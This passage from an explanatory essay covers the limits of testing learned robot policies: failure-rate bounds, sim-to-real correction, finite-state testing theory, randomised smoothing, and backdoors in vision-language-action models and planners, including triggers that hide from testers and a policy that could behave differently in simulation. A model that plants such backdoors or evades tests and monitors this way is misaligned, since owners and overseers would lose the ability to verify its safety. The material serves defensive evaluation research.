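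To test a printed card, the owner could set $r_1$ to 1 if the arm fails with that card and 0 if it succeeds, and score the blank card as $r_0$ in the same way. With every bet at 0.5, a scene where the arm fails only with the printed card multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a scene where it fails only with the blank card halves it. Scenes with the same result for both cards leave the stake unchanged. After eight failures with the printed card alone and none with the blank card alone, the stake is $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$ and she can stop. If the arm had also failed once with the blank card alone, she would have needed two more failures with the printed card alone.

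N-SCORE also accepts graded scores, such as how much of the task the arm completed. Snyder and colleagues tested it on more than 4,500 real rollouts and 2,000 simulated ones. It needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests of a fixed size, and up to 50% fewer than the best earlier method for yes-or-no results. Abuelsamen cites a difference that took 80 trials to establish from successes and failures but 18 from a continuous score.

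These reductions in the number of rollouts don't apply to claims that a failure is rare. Even if every rollout succeeds, the owner needs about 300 to claim a failure rate below 1%. With fewer, an arm that fails 1% of the time would be too likely to succeed in all of them.

### What the bound assumes

The formulas assume that rollouts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next. In a simulator, repeating one scene 300 times with the same random seed gives no more evidence than running it once. On a real bench, the arm may nudge the tray out of place and then miss it several times in a row, so those misses aren't independent.

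A factory robot's jobs may not be independent, because nobody resets the scene between them. In *HolidayFactory 1.0*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated benchmark for such work and warn that treating jobs from the same run as independent would make the results look more certain than they are. Suppose the owner runs 30 sessions of ten jobs each, without a failure. In the worst case, the state of the bench at the start of a session determines all ten results, so she has 30 independent results instead of 300, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5% instead of 1%. Independence also matters for predictions. If jobs are independent, a policy that succeeds at 95% of them completes 20 in a row only 36% of the time.

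The policy also has to stay the same during the test. Zhou and colleagues ran nine sets of 50 rollouts with one policy over about 11 hours. The first seven sets gave similar success rates, but after about eight hours the policy did worse, which they attribute to overheating motors. The weights hadn't changed, but the same commands no longer had the same effect. The team now lets the motors cool for 20 minutes every six hours. In a 60-day test, worn gripper pads, a replaced lamp or a software update from the company could also change the success rate. If an update changes the policy, the earlier runs no longer count and the test has to start again.

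A person or a program also has to recognise the failures. When Zhou and colleagues checked 50 automatic rollouts, they found three that their system had wrongly counted as successes. If a judge notices only a share $s$ of the failures, $N$ apparently clean rollouts give an upper bound of about $3/(sN)$ on the failure rate. If the judge misses half the failures, 300 apparently clean rollouts give a bound of 2%.

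Their system also repeats any rollout in which a motor fails, often after harsh contact with the scene, and excludes the original from its results. This is reasonable for comparing how well policies open a drawer. But if the owner wants to know how often the arm hits something, the excluded rollouts are the ones she most needs.

The test scenes must also match the scenes in which the arm is used. Suppose the arm runs in dim evening light 2% of the time, but its owner tested it only in daylight. Her 300 clean rollouts limit the daylight failure rate to 1%, but they give no evidence about evenings, when the arm might always fail. Her bound on the overall failure rate is therefore $0.98 \times 1\% + 2\%$, or about 3%. She could add evening scenes to the test, but an attacker can choose scenes that she would never think to add.

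### When someone chooses the scene

Imagine that the arm always drops the scissors in one scene out of every million and never in any other. The bad scene might be a particular arrangement of clutter, or contain a trigger that someone planted during training. The chance that the arm passes 30,000 random rollouts is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{30{,}000} \approx e^{-0.03} \approx 97\%$$

The owner would almost certainly finish her 60-day test without a failure and conclude that the rate is below one in 10,000, which would be correct for random scenes. She would need about three million rollouts, or 16 years at 500 a day, to have a 95% chance of encountering the bad scene. A visitor who knows the scene can set it up and make the arm fail every time.

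The random test and the attacker are concerned with different quantities. If $D(x)$ is the probability of scene $x$ in ordinary use and $p(x)$ is the arm's failure rate in that scene, the two are

$$\bar p = \sum_x D(x)\,p(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_{\text{attack}} = \max_{x \in X} p(x)$$

where $X$ contains every scene the threat model lets the attacker create. Random rollouts put a bound on the average, $\bar p$. If $\bar p$ is below one in 10,000, the scenes in which the arm always fails can together make up no more than one ten-thousandth of ordinary use. The attacker needs only one of them.

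More rollouts of the same kind don't change this, but rollouts drawn from a different population can help. Suppose the owner has a program that designs printed cards. She tests 300 of its cards, chosen at random, and none makes the arm drop the scissors. She can then say with 95% confidence that the next card from that program has less than a 1% chance of making the arm drop them. She can use this bound to compare policies, but it doesn't cover an attacker with a better program.

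It may not even protect her against the same program. If each new card has an independent 1% chance of working and the attacker can try 300 cards before anyone notices, the chance that at least one works is about 95%. A failure rate that would be tolerable for accidents is therefore little evidence of security unless the threat model also limits the number of attempts.

### What simulated runs can add

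Simulated rollouts are cheap, but a simulator can be wrong about friction, lighting or contact, so 100,000 of them may measure the wrong rate very precisely. Badithela and colleagues correct for this by running some of the scenes in both places. Let $Y_i$ be the real score in scene $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated one. With $n$ scenes run both ways, chosen at random, and $m$ more run only in simulation, their estimate of average real performance is

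$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n+m}\sum_{i=1}^{n+m} f_i$$

The second term is the average simulated score, and the first corrects it by adding the average difference between real and simulated scores in the paired scenes. Suppose the workbench arm succeeds in 42 of 60 real rollouts (70%) and 48 of the 60 matching simulated ones (80%), a difference of −10 percentage points. If it succeeds in 78% of all 760 simulated scenes, the real arm's estimated success rate is 68%.

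With enough simulated scenes, the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction. Simulation therefore helps only when the difference $Y - f$ between the real score $Y$ and the simulated score $f$ varies less from scene to scene than $Y$ does. If the two scores vary equally, their correlation has to be above 0.5 for simulation to help.

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a real arm and in a simulated copy of its workspace. They used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and gave partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and its real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 objects tested both ways and 700 more tested only in simulation, the team narrowed the 90% confidence interval on its average score from 0.187 to 0.16. For the same precision, this method needed over 25% fewer real trials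 than real tests alone. For a version of π0, with a correlation of 0.59, it needed over 20% fewer. When the team tested π0 only from its three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation didn't help.

These savings help in measuring an average, but they don't make it practical to measure rare failures. Suppose the workbench arm and its simulated copy get the same result in all 60 paired scenes, and the simulated arm then completes a million further rollouts without a failure. By the zero-failure formula, the real arm's result could still differ from the simulated one in up to 4.9% of scenes, and each difference could be a real failure that didn't occur in simulation. Without other evidence that the simulator is accurate, the million rollouts can't lower the bound on the real arm's failure rate much below 4.9%.

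Simulators often agree with reality better on average than in a particular case. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) took policies trained only on real-world data and tested them on 120 simulated tasks. They report that the overall results correlate with those of a real-world benchmark. This helps a buyer choose between policies, but it doesn't establish that a policy that fails in a simulated scene will also fail in the real one. In one case that Abuelsamen takes from Zhou and colleagues' results, a policy succeeded at a task in 6 of 50 simulated rollouts and 47 of 50 real ones.

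There is even less evidence for attacked inputs. Badithela and colleagues' paired scenes contain ordinary objects in ordinary positions, and Zhou and colleagues' stations don't support tests with altered lighting, camera angles or distracting objects. The closest evidence comes from the attack studies. Success rates with Goel and colleagues' two altered plugs were similar in simulation and on the real robot, but Wang and colleagues' patches increased failures much more in simulation than in the real world.

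Simulated and real results may agree less under attack than in ordinary scenes. A search for the worst simulated scene tends to find scenes where the simulator exaggerates the danger, and it will miss attacks that depend on something the simulator leaves out, such as glare from glossy paper. A correction measured in ordinary scenes fixes neither problem, so to correct simulated results for printed cards, the owner has to run some of the cards on the real bench.

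### Very low failure rates

Proving that failures are rare was already difficult before robots learned their policies. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They looked at software that aircraft need to stay in the air, for which the target can be one failure in a billion hours. By the $3/N$ rule, showing that software meets this target takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand.

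Butler and Finelli also considered running several separately written programs and combining their outputs by vote. If the programs failed independently, modest tests of each would be enough. But to show that they do, testers would have to measure the rate of joint failures, which are as rare as the failures they originally set out to measure.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), partly by a Bayesian argument. Suppose the owner begins with no idea of the arm's failure rate and treats every value of $p$ as equally likely. After $N$ clean rollouts, the chance that the next $N$ are also clean is

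$$\frac{N+1}{2N+1} \approx \frac{1}{2}$$

After 300 clean rollouts, a tester should give even odds that the next 300 will also be clean. Littlewood and Strigini considered other kinds of evidence, such as good engineering practice, and concluded that adding them to testing still isn't enough to demonstrate very high reliability.

Most robots arguably don't need a failure rate as low as an aircraft's. If the workbench arm runs 20 times a day and fails once in 10,000 rollouts, it fails about every 16 months, which may be acceptable if failing only means dropping the scissors on the floor. A company with many robots can also collect evidence faster. A thousand arms that each run 500 rollouts a day complete three million in six days. But people work beside those arms during the rollouts, and a company that changes the policy every month has to start collecting evidence again each time.

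Testers can also run rare conditions more often than they occur and correct for it afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose very dim light occurs in one scene in 1,000. The owner simulates 500 dim scenes and 500 normal ones, and the arm fails in 100 of the dim ones and none of the others. Her estimate of the failure rate is $0.001 \times 20\%$, or one in 5,000. If she had drawn 1,000 scenes at their ordinary frequency, only about one would have been dim. Badithela and colleagues note that researchers have used importance sampling for self-driving cars, but that it is hard to model how often each condition really occurs. It also works only for dangers the tester already suspects. The 500 rollouts without a failure in normal light are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.6% there, which is 30 times her estimate.

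A third reply combines testing with proof. In 2012, Littlewood and John Rushby analysed systems with two protective parts, one tested and the other simple enough that it may be perfect. They showed that

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{tested part fails}) \times P(\text{simple part is not perfect})$$

Suppose 300 clean rollouts show that the arm's policy commands a dangerous speed in at most 1% of scenes. Engineers have also written a separate speed limiter in a few lines of code and proved it correct, and they estimate a one in 1,000 chance of a mistake in the proof or its assumptions. With the limiter in place, the arm moves dangerously fast in at most one scene in 100,000. Supporting that figure by testing alone would have taken 300,000 clean rollouts.

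An attacker can undo most of this. If a visitor's card makes the policy command a dangerous speed every time, the first factor rises from 1% to 100%, and only the limiter's one in 1,000 remains. That number is the engineers' estimate of the probability that the limiter contains a mistake, not how often it fails. If there is a mistake, an attacker who finds it can exploit it in every rollout.

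## What tests from outside cannot rule out

A bound on the arm's failure rate depends on the policy being the same function in the next rollout as it was in the test. Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, proved in 1956 that no finite test of an unknown machine can establish this.

### A machine that passes and then changes

Moore studied machines with a finite number of internal states. At each step, such a machine receives an input, produces an output and moves to its next state by a fixed rule. The tester chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs, though she may use several identical copies that start in the same state. Moore showed that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would give the same outputs in that experiment but different outputs in a further one.

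The workbench arm is enough to show why. Suppose the owner's longest test lasts $n$ steps, counted from when the policy's program started. From her policy $\pi$ we can construct another:

$$\pi'(h_t) = \begin{cases} \pi(h_t) & t \le n \\ \text{open the gripper} & t > n \end{cases}$$

Both policies returned the same actions in every test she ran. A test of $n+1$ steps would tell them apart, but repeating the construction with $n+1$ in place of $n$ gives a policy that passes that test too. The counter needs very little memory. It can count the 1.5 million steps in a thousand rollouts of 1,500 commands with 21 bits. With 64 bits, at 50 commands a second, it would take more than 11 billion years to run out.

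Fields (2012) writes in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* that tests can show that a machine has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more. He adds that people can still build a model of the machine and rely on it, as scientists do all the time, but they can't treat the model as proven complete.

The theorem is therefore no reason to suspect that the workbench arm contains a counter. Training on demonstrations of scissors going into a tray is unlikely to produce one. The theorem matters more when somebody may have built the policy to pass the owner's tests.

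### What makes a finite test sufficient

A tester can settle the question if she knows an upper limit on the machine's number of states and can reliably return it to its starting state. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, gives a method for comparing a known machine with $n$ states to another with at most $m$. If the two give the same outputs on a particular finite list of input sequences, they give the same outputs on every sequence.

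Imagine a simple gripper controller that receives either "press" or "wait" at each step. A press closes an open gripper and opens a closed one, and a wait does nothing, so the controller has two states. The test sequences lead the controller to each state, try each input there, and finish with a press, which reveals the state it has reached. If the controller on the bench has no more than two states, three runs are enough:

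- wait, press
- press, press, press
- press, wait, press

Suppose the controller on the bench has a third state and opens the gripper if it receives two "wait" inputs in a row while the gripper is closed. It passes all three runs, then drops the scissors the first time the arm pauses for two steps. A tester who allows for a third state has to insert each possible input in turn before the final press, which doubles the number of runs to six. One of these runs, "press, wait, wait, press", exposes the fault.

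Each further state doubles the number, so the tester needs $3 \times 2^{m-2}$ runs. If the controller may have 22 states, which fit in five binary digits of memory, she needs about 3.1 million runs. A controller that drops the scissors after 21 waits has 22 states. One run with 21 waits would catch it, but a tester who doesn't know what to look for has to cover every pattern of that length.

With $k$ possible inputs, the number of runs grows roughly as $k^{\,m-n}$. Chow worked through three real designs by hand, assuming no extra states. A graphics program with seven states and 18 inputs needed about 400 sequences, a process controller with five states and four inputs needed 48, and part of a telephone system, simplified to 11 states and five inputs, needed 135. Allowing for one extra state in the graphics program would raise its total to roughly 7,000. Chow left the choice of $m$ to human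 judgement, and the guarantee may not hold if that estimate is too low.

### Policies with memory

Chow's method is infeasible for a camera-driven policy because $k$ is the number of possible observations, and the arm's two images alone allow about $10^{725{,}000}$. Even if the owner knew that her policy used only the latest observation, which would rule out a counter, she would still have to try every observation once.

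A policy's memory increases the number of states it can have. Peleska (2008) notes that hardware always limits how many states a system can have, but that this limit is far too high for such tests to be practical. For example, a policy that stores a thousand 16-bit values in memory could have up to $2^{16{,}000}$ states, or about $10^{4{,}816}$.

The reset is also hard to guarantee, because clearing the memory values in the policy's program doesn't reset the computer's clock, delete a file that the program wrote to disk or erase a conversation stored on a company's server. *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing from a Finite State Machine* points out that faults involving extra states may appear only in long tests, and that each reset breaks a long test into shorter ones. If the arm normally works all afternoon without a restart, a thousand 30-second rollouts with a reset after each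 one are poor evidence about its fourth hour, so the owner also needs some tests that last an afternoon.

Attackers can also use a robot's memory, for instance by leaving something in it that affects a later task. Liu and colleagues found that researchers have studied attacks on perception and on the action interface far more than attacks on a robot's stored context and long-term memory.

### Updates and simulated cameras

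Fields restates Moore's theorem as the claim that no finite series of observations can show that every observation came from the same system. This applies to hosted policies, because a company that runs the arm's policy on its own servers could replace the weights on Tuesday night. The owner's rollouts from Monday and Wednesday would not prove that she had tested the same policy on both days.

A policy could also behave well in a simulator and differently on a real bench. Real cameras add noise, blur and lens distortion that simulators only approximate, so the images may contain enough information for a policy to tell the two apart. There is no well-established case of a robot policy doing this on its own, but one that did would pass any number of simulated rollouts, and only tests with real cameras could reveal the difference.

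### Backdoors that tests cannot find

Random scenes are unlikely to include the trigger of a backdoor planted during training, as the earlier calculation with one bad scene in a million showed. Three million rollouts would probably have found that scene, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor much better than that.

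Their construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The trainer adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier, a program that assigns each input to a category. The check treats one part of the input as a message and another as its signature. The classifier answers normally when the signature is invalid, as it almost always is, and gives the answer the trainer chooses when the signature is valid.

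According to the theorem, an efficient tester who can only query the classifier can't tell it from the original, or feasibly find even one input on which the two differ. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

The paper is about classifiers, but a signature check can also be added to a function that returns joint angles. If the workbench arm's policy contained one, a guided search would do no better than random rollouts. The owner's evolutionary search worked because some scenes brought the scissors closer to the edge than others, whereas a nearly valid signature has no more effect than a random one. If she caught the arm dropping the scissors and saved the images, she could replay them, but with this construction, seeing triggered inputs doesn't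 help anyone make a new one.

This backdoor would be awkward to use on a bench because the attacker has to control exact digits in the image, and camera noise changes those digits from one frame to the next. An attacker who can edit the images before they reach the policy avoids this problem. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make the trigger work despite small disturbances.

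An expert who read the weights might notice the signature check, because the construction doesn't hide it. For some kinds of model, even reading the weights wouldn't reveal tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues studied a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random numbers that training never changes. A dishonest trainer can run the agreed training program on the agreed data and tamper only with those random numbers. No efficient method can then distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, even with all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a similar construction for one-layer ReLU networks, based on a different assumption.

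Training adjusts a VLA's weights over many steps, so VLAs are not networks of this kind. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training. Another weakness for the attacker is that the trigger is the same small change for every input, so anyone who compares one triggered input with its original can trigger the backdoor at will.

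### Backdoors in robots

The backdoors that researchers have planted in robot policies are much cruder. *BadVLA* (2025) reports that its attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time in simulation and barely affected ordinary performance, but its trigger only disrupts the task. In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (2025), the trigger was an object in the scene, and the policy achieved the attacker's goal in 97% of cases when the object was present. Without the object, the policy did as well as one with no backdoor.

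Liu and colleagues list words, physical objects, patterns in the robot's own state and action chunks as possible backdoor triggers. An owner who tests only printed cards, even hundreds of them, would miss a backdoor triggered by a particular angle of the robot's elbow.

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025; presented at the robotics conference IROS 2026) studied planners instead of VLAs. The attacker cannot change the language model that writes the plans. But a small set of extra parameters adapts that model to a household robot, and the attacker either trains those parameters or supplies the training data. The trigger is a nonsense word in the instruction.

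The team tried this on seven language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and gave each two trigger words. The models produced every step of the harmful plan for 97.3% to 100% of instructions that contained a trigger. For instructions without a trigger, they scored 99.4% to 100% on a measure of safe planning.

Ordinary tests of usefulness didn't reveal the backdoor either. The researchers ran plans from five of the models for six household tasks in a simulator, without trigger words. Average success was 2 to 7 percentage points higher with the backdoor than without it, so a buyer who compared only the averages would have had no reason for suspicion. Success on individual tasks changed far more. With the backdoor, Llama-2's success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, and its success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%.

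On a real robot arm with a toy knife, the instruction "serve apple" followed by a trigger word led to a plan that ended with cutting a toy hand. This was a demonstration, so it shows that the robot could carry out such a plan but gives no success rate.

A tester could have found some of these backdoors through the planner's inputs and outputs. The team also planted ten or twenty triggers at once and measured how often a random word set off the harmful plan. With triggers chosen by older methods, up to 71.6% of words did, so a tester would have needed to try only a few. With the team's own triggers, the rate was 2.5% for the planner with ten triggers and 1.6% for the one with twenty. If each word is an independent try, a tester who adds a different nonsense word to each of 120 instructions has about a 95% chance of exposing the planner with ten triggers. This requires her to think of adding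 nonsense words and to put them where the trigger would go. With Goldwasser and colleagues' signatures, she would find no such accidental triggers.

### What the precautions assume

Clearing the policy's memory between tasks stops a hidden counter from carrying over from one task to the next. If nothing survives the reset and no task lasts longer than two minutes, the policy can't delay a behavior until its millionth step. The owner can make this more credible by restarting the program from a read-only copy, on a computer with no network connection and no access to the date. Clearing the memory doesn't stop a trigger on the bench, because the cameras record it again in every rollout. It also removes any benefit of remembering earlier tasks.

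Signed weights protect the owner against a different risk. The developer signs the file, and the owner checks that nobody has altered it since. She still has to trust the developer and everyone who supplied the developer's data. Li and colleagues point out that developers often train VLAs on demonstrations from varied, possibly unvetted sources. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection, combines about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions.

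The signature also has to cover everything that affects the policy. In the Binghamton study, the large language model was clean, so its signature would have been valid even though the small set of added parameters carried the backdoor. This could easily happen in practice. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, says in Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use a third party's.

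A stricter form of tracing would have the trainer prove that the training ran as agreed. Goldwasser and colleagues consider cryptographic methods for this but find limits. The proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. It must also cover the random numbers used in training, because their second construction tampers only with those. The approach suits a customer who only rents computing power, because someone who hires a company for its expertise can't specify the training in advance.

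Further training by the owner does not reliably remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one that computes the same function but is unchanged by ordinary gradient training. An owner who tried to teach her robot arm a new task would notice that it never learned. But the researchers also find that most natural versions of the signature check survive ordinary gradient training.

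Retesting after every update ensures that the results apply to the current policy, provided the owner knows when updates happen. If the policy runs on a company's servers, she can save a hundred pairs of images and send them again each morning with the same joint readings, the same instruction and, if the service allows it, the same starting noise. If the answers differ, something has changed, though it may only be the rounding on a different graphics card. The policy may also have changed in a way that affects only other images, in which case the answers would be identical. Even a full new set of rollouts is no more likely than the old set to include a trigger.

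Another precaution is to watch the robot in use and stop it before it does harm. The Binghamton team built PROTEA, a system in which a language model reviews each step of a plan in light of the earlier steps. According to Gadget, PROTEA would let a robot throw away a cardboard box unless the robot had just put someone's medicine inside. Shiqi Zhang, who helped lead the work, describes the system as "reasonably accurate" at telling harmful plans from benign ones.

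This assumes that the danger is visible in time. A plan that ends with "cut hand" is easy to recognize as dangerous, but a VLA returns only joint angles, and the angles that carry scissors over the edge of the bench may look ordinary until the gripper opens. A monitor on the VLA therefore has to use positions and speeds, like the protective layers described earlier, or the policy's activations. Recordings help after an incident but cannot prevent it.

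### What randomised smoothing can certify

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee about inputs that nobody has tried, using queries alone. The owner adds random noise to the camera images many times, asks the policy about each noisy copy, and acts on the most common answer. To keep the answers simple, let $f(o)$ be whether the policy keeps the gripper closed for observation $o$. The smoothed policy is

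$$g(o) = \text{the most common value of } f(o + \eta), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise in each pixel value. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if the most common answer has a probability of at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half, then $g$ gives the same answer for any change to the image smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

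The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The guarantee avoids the earlier difficulties because it comes from the averaging, which the owner does herself. It holds whatever the network contains, including a backdoor.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.25, and the gripper is holding the scissors over the edge of the bench. The owner tries 1,000 noisy copies of the two images, and the policy keeps the gripper closed every time. With 95% confidence, $p$ is at least 0.997, so $R$ is about 0.69. No change smaller than $R$ can make the smoothed policy open the gripper at that moment.

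A change of 0.69, spread evenly over all 301,056 numbers in the two images, moves each number by about a third of one brightness level out of 255. That limit covers a faint pattern added to the image file, but not turning up the lamp by 1%, which amounts to a change of about 2.7 if the average pixel value is 0.5.

A new object is much further outside the guarantee. Suppose a printed card fills 20 by 20 pixels of the overhead image and changes each of their 1,200 colour values by half the full range. The size of the change is $0.5 \times \sqrt{1{,}200} \approx 17$, or 25 times the certified limit. To extend the guarantee to the card with the same number of queries, the owner would need noise more than six times as strong as the full range of brightness, which would hide the scissors.

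Goldwasser and colleagues reach the same conclusion for backdoors. Smoothing neutralises a trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does, but a trainer who knows the strength of the noise can design a trigger that needs a larger change. Stronger noise also makes the classifier less accurate. They suggest that people should be able to notice large changes in other ways, but nobody is likely to notice one more card on a cluttered workbench.

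Smoothing is also slow. At 73 milliseconds per query, 1,000 queries take over a minute for a single decision, although a computer can process many copies at once. In 2021 Aounon Kumar, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proved a version for whole rollouts that needs only one noisy observation per decision. If a fraction $p$ of noisy rollouts succeed without an attack, then under attack the success rate is at least

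$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $B$ is the total size of the attacker's changes over the whole rollout. The owner has to add the noise after the attacker's last chance to alter the images.

If the arm completes 300 noisy rollouts without a failure, $p$ is at least 99% with 95% confidence. An attacker whose total change to the observations is at most 0.25 could then raise the failure rate to at most about 9%. Ordinary rollouts can't provide this guarantee against someone who chooses the inputs. But if the printed card stays in view for 40 observations, its total change is about 110, and the formula gives a minimum success rate of practically zero. The arm may still put the scissors in the tray every time, but the owner has to test it with the card on the bench to find out.
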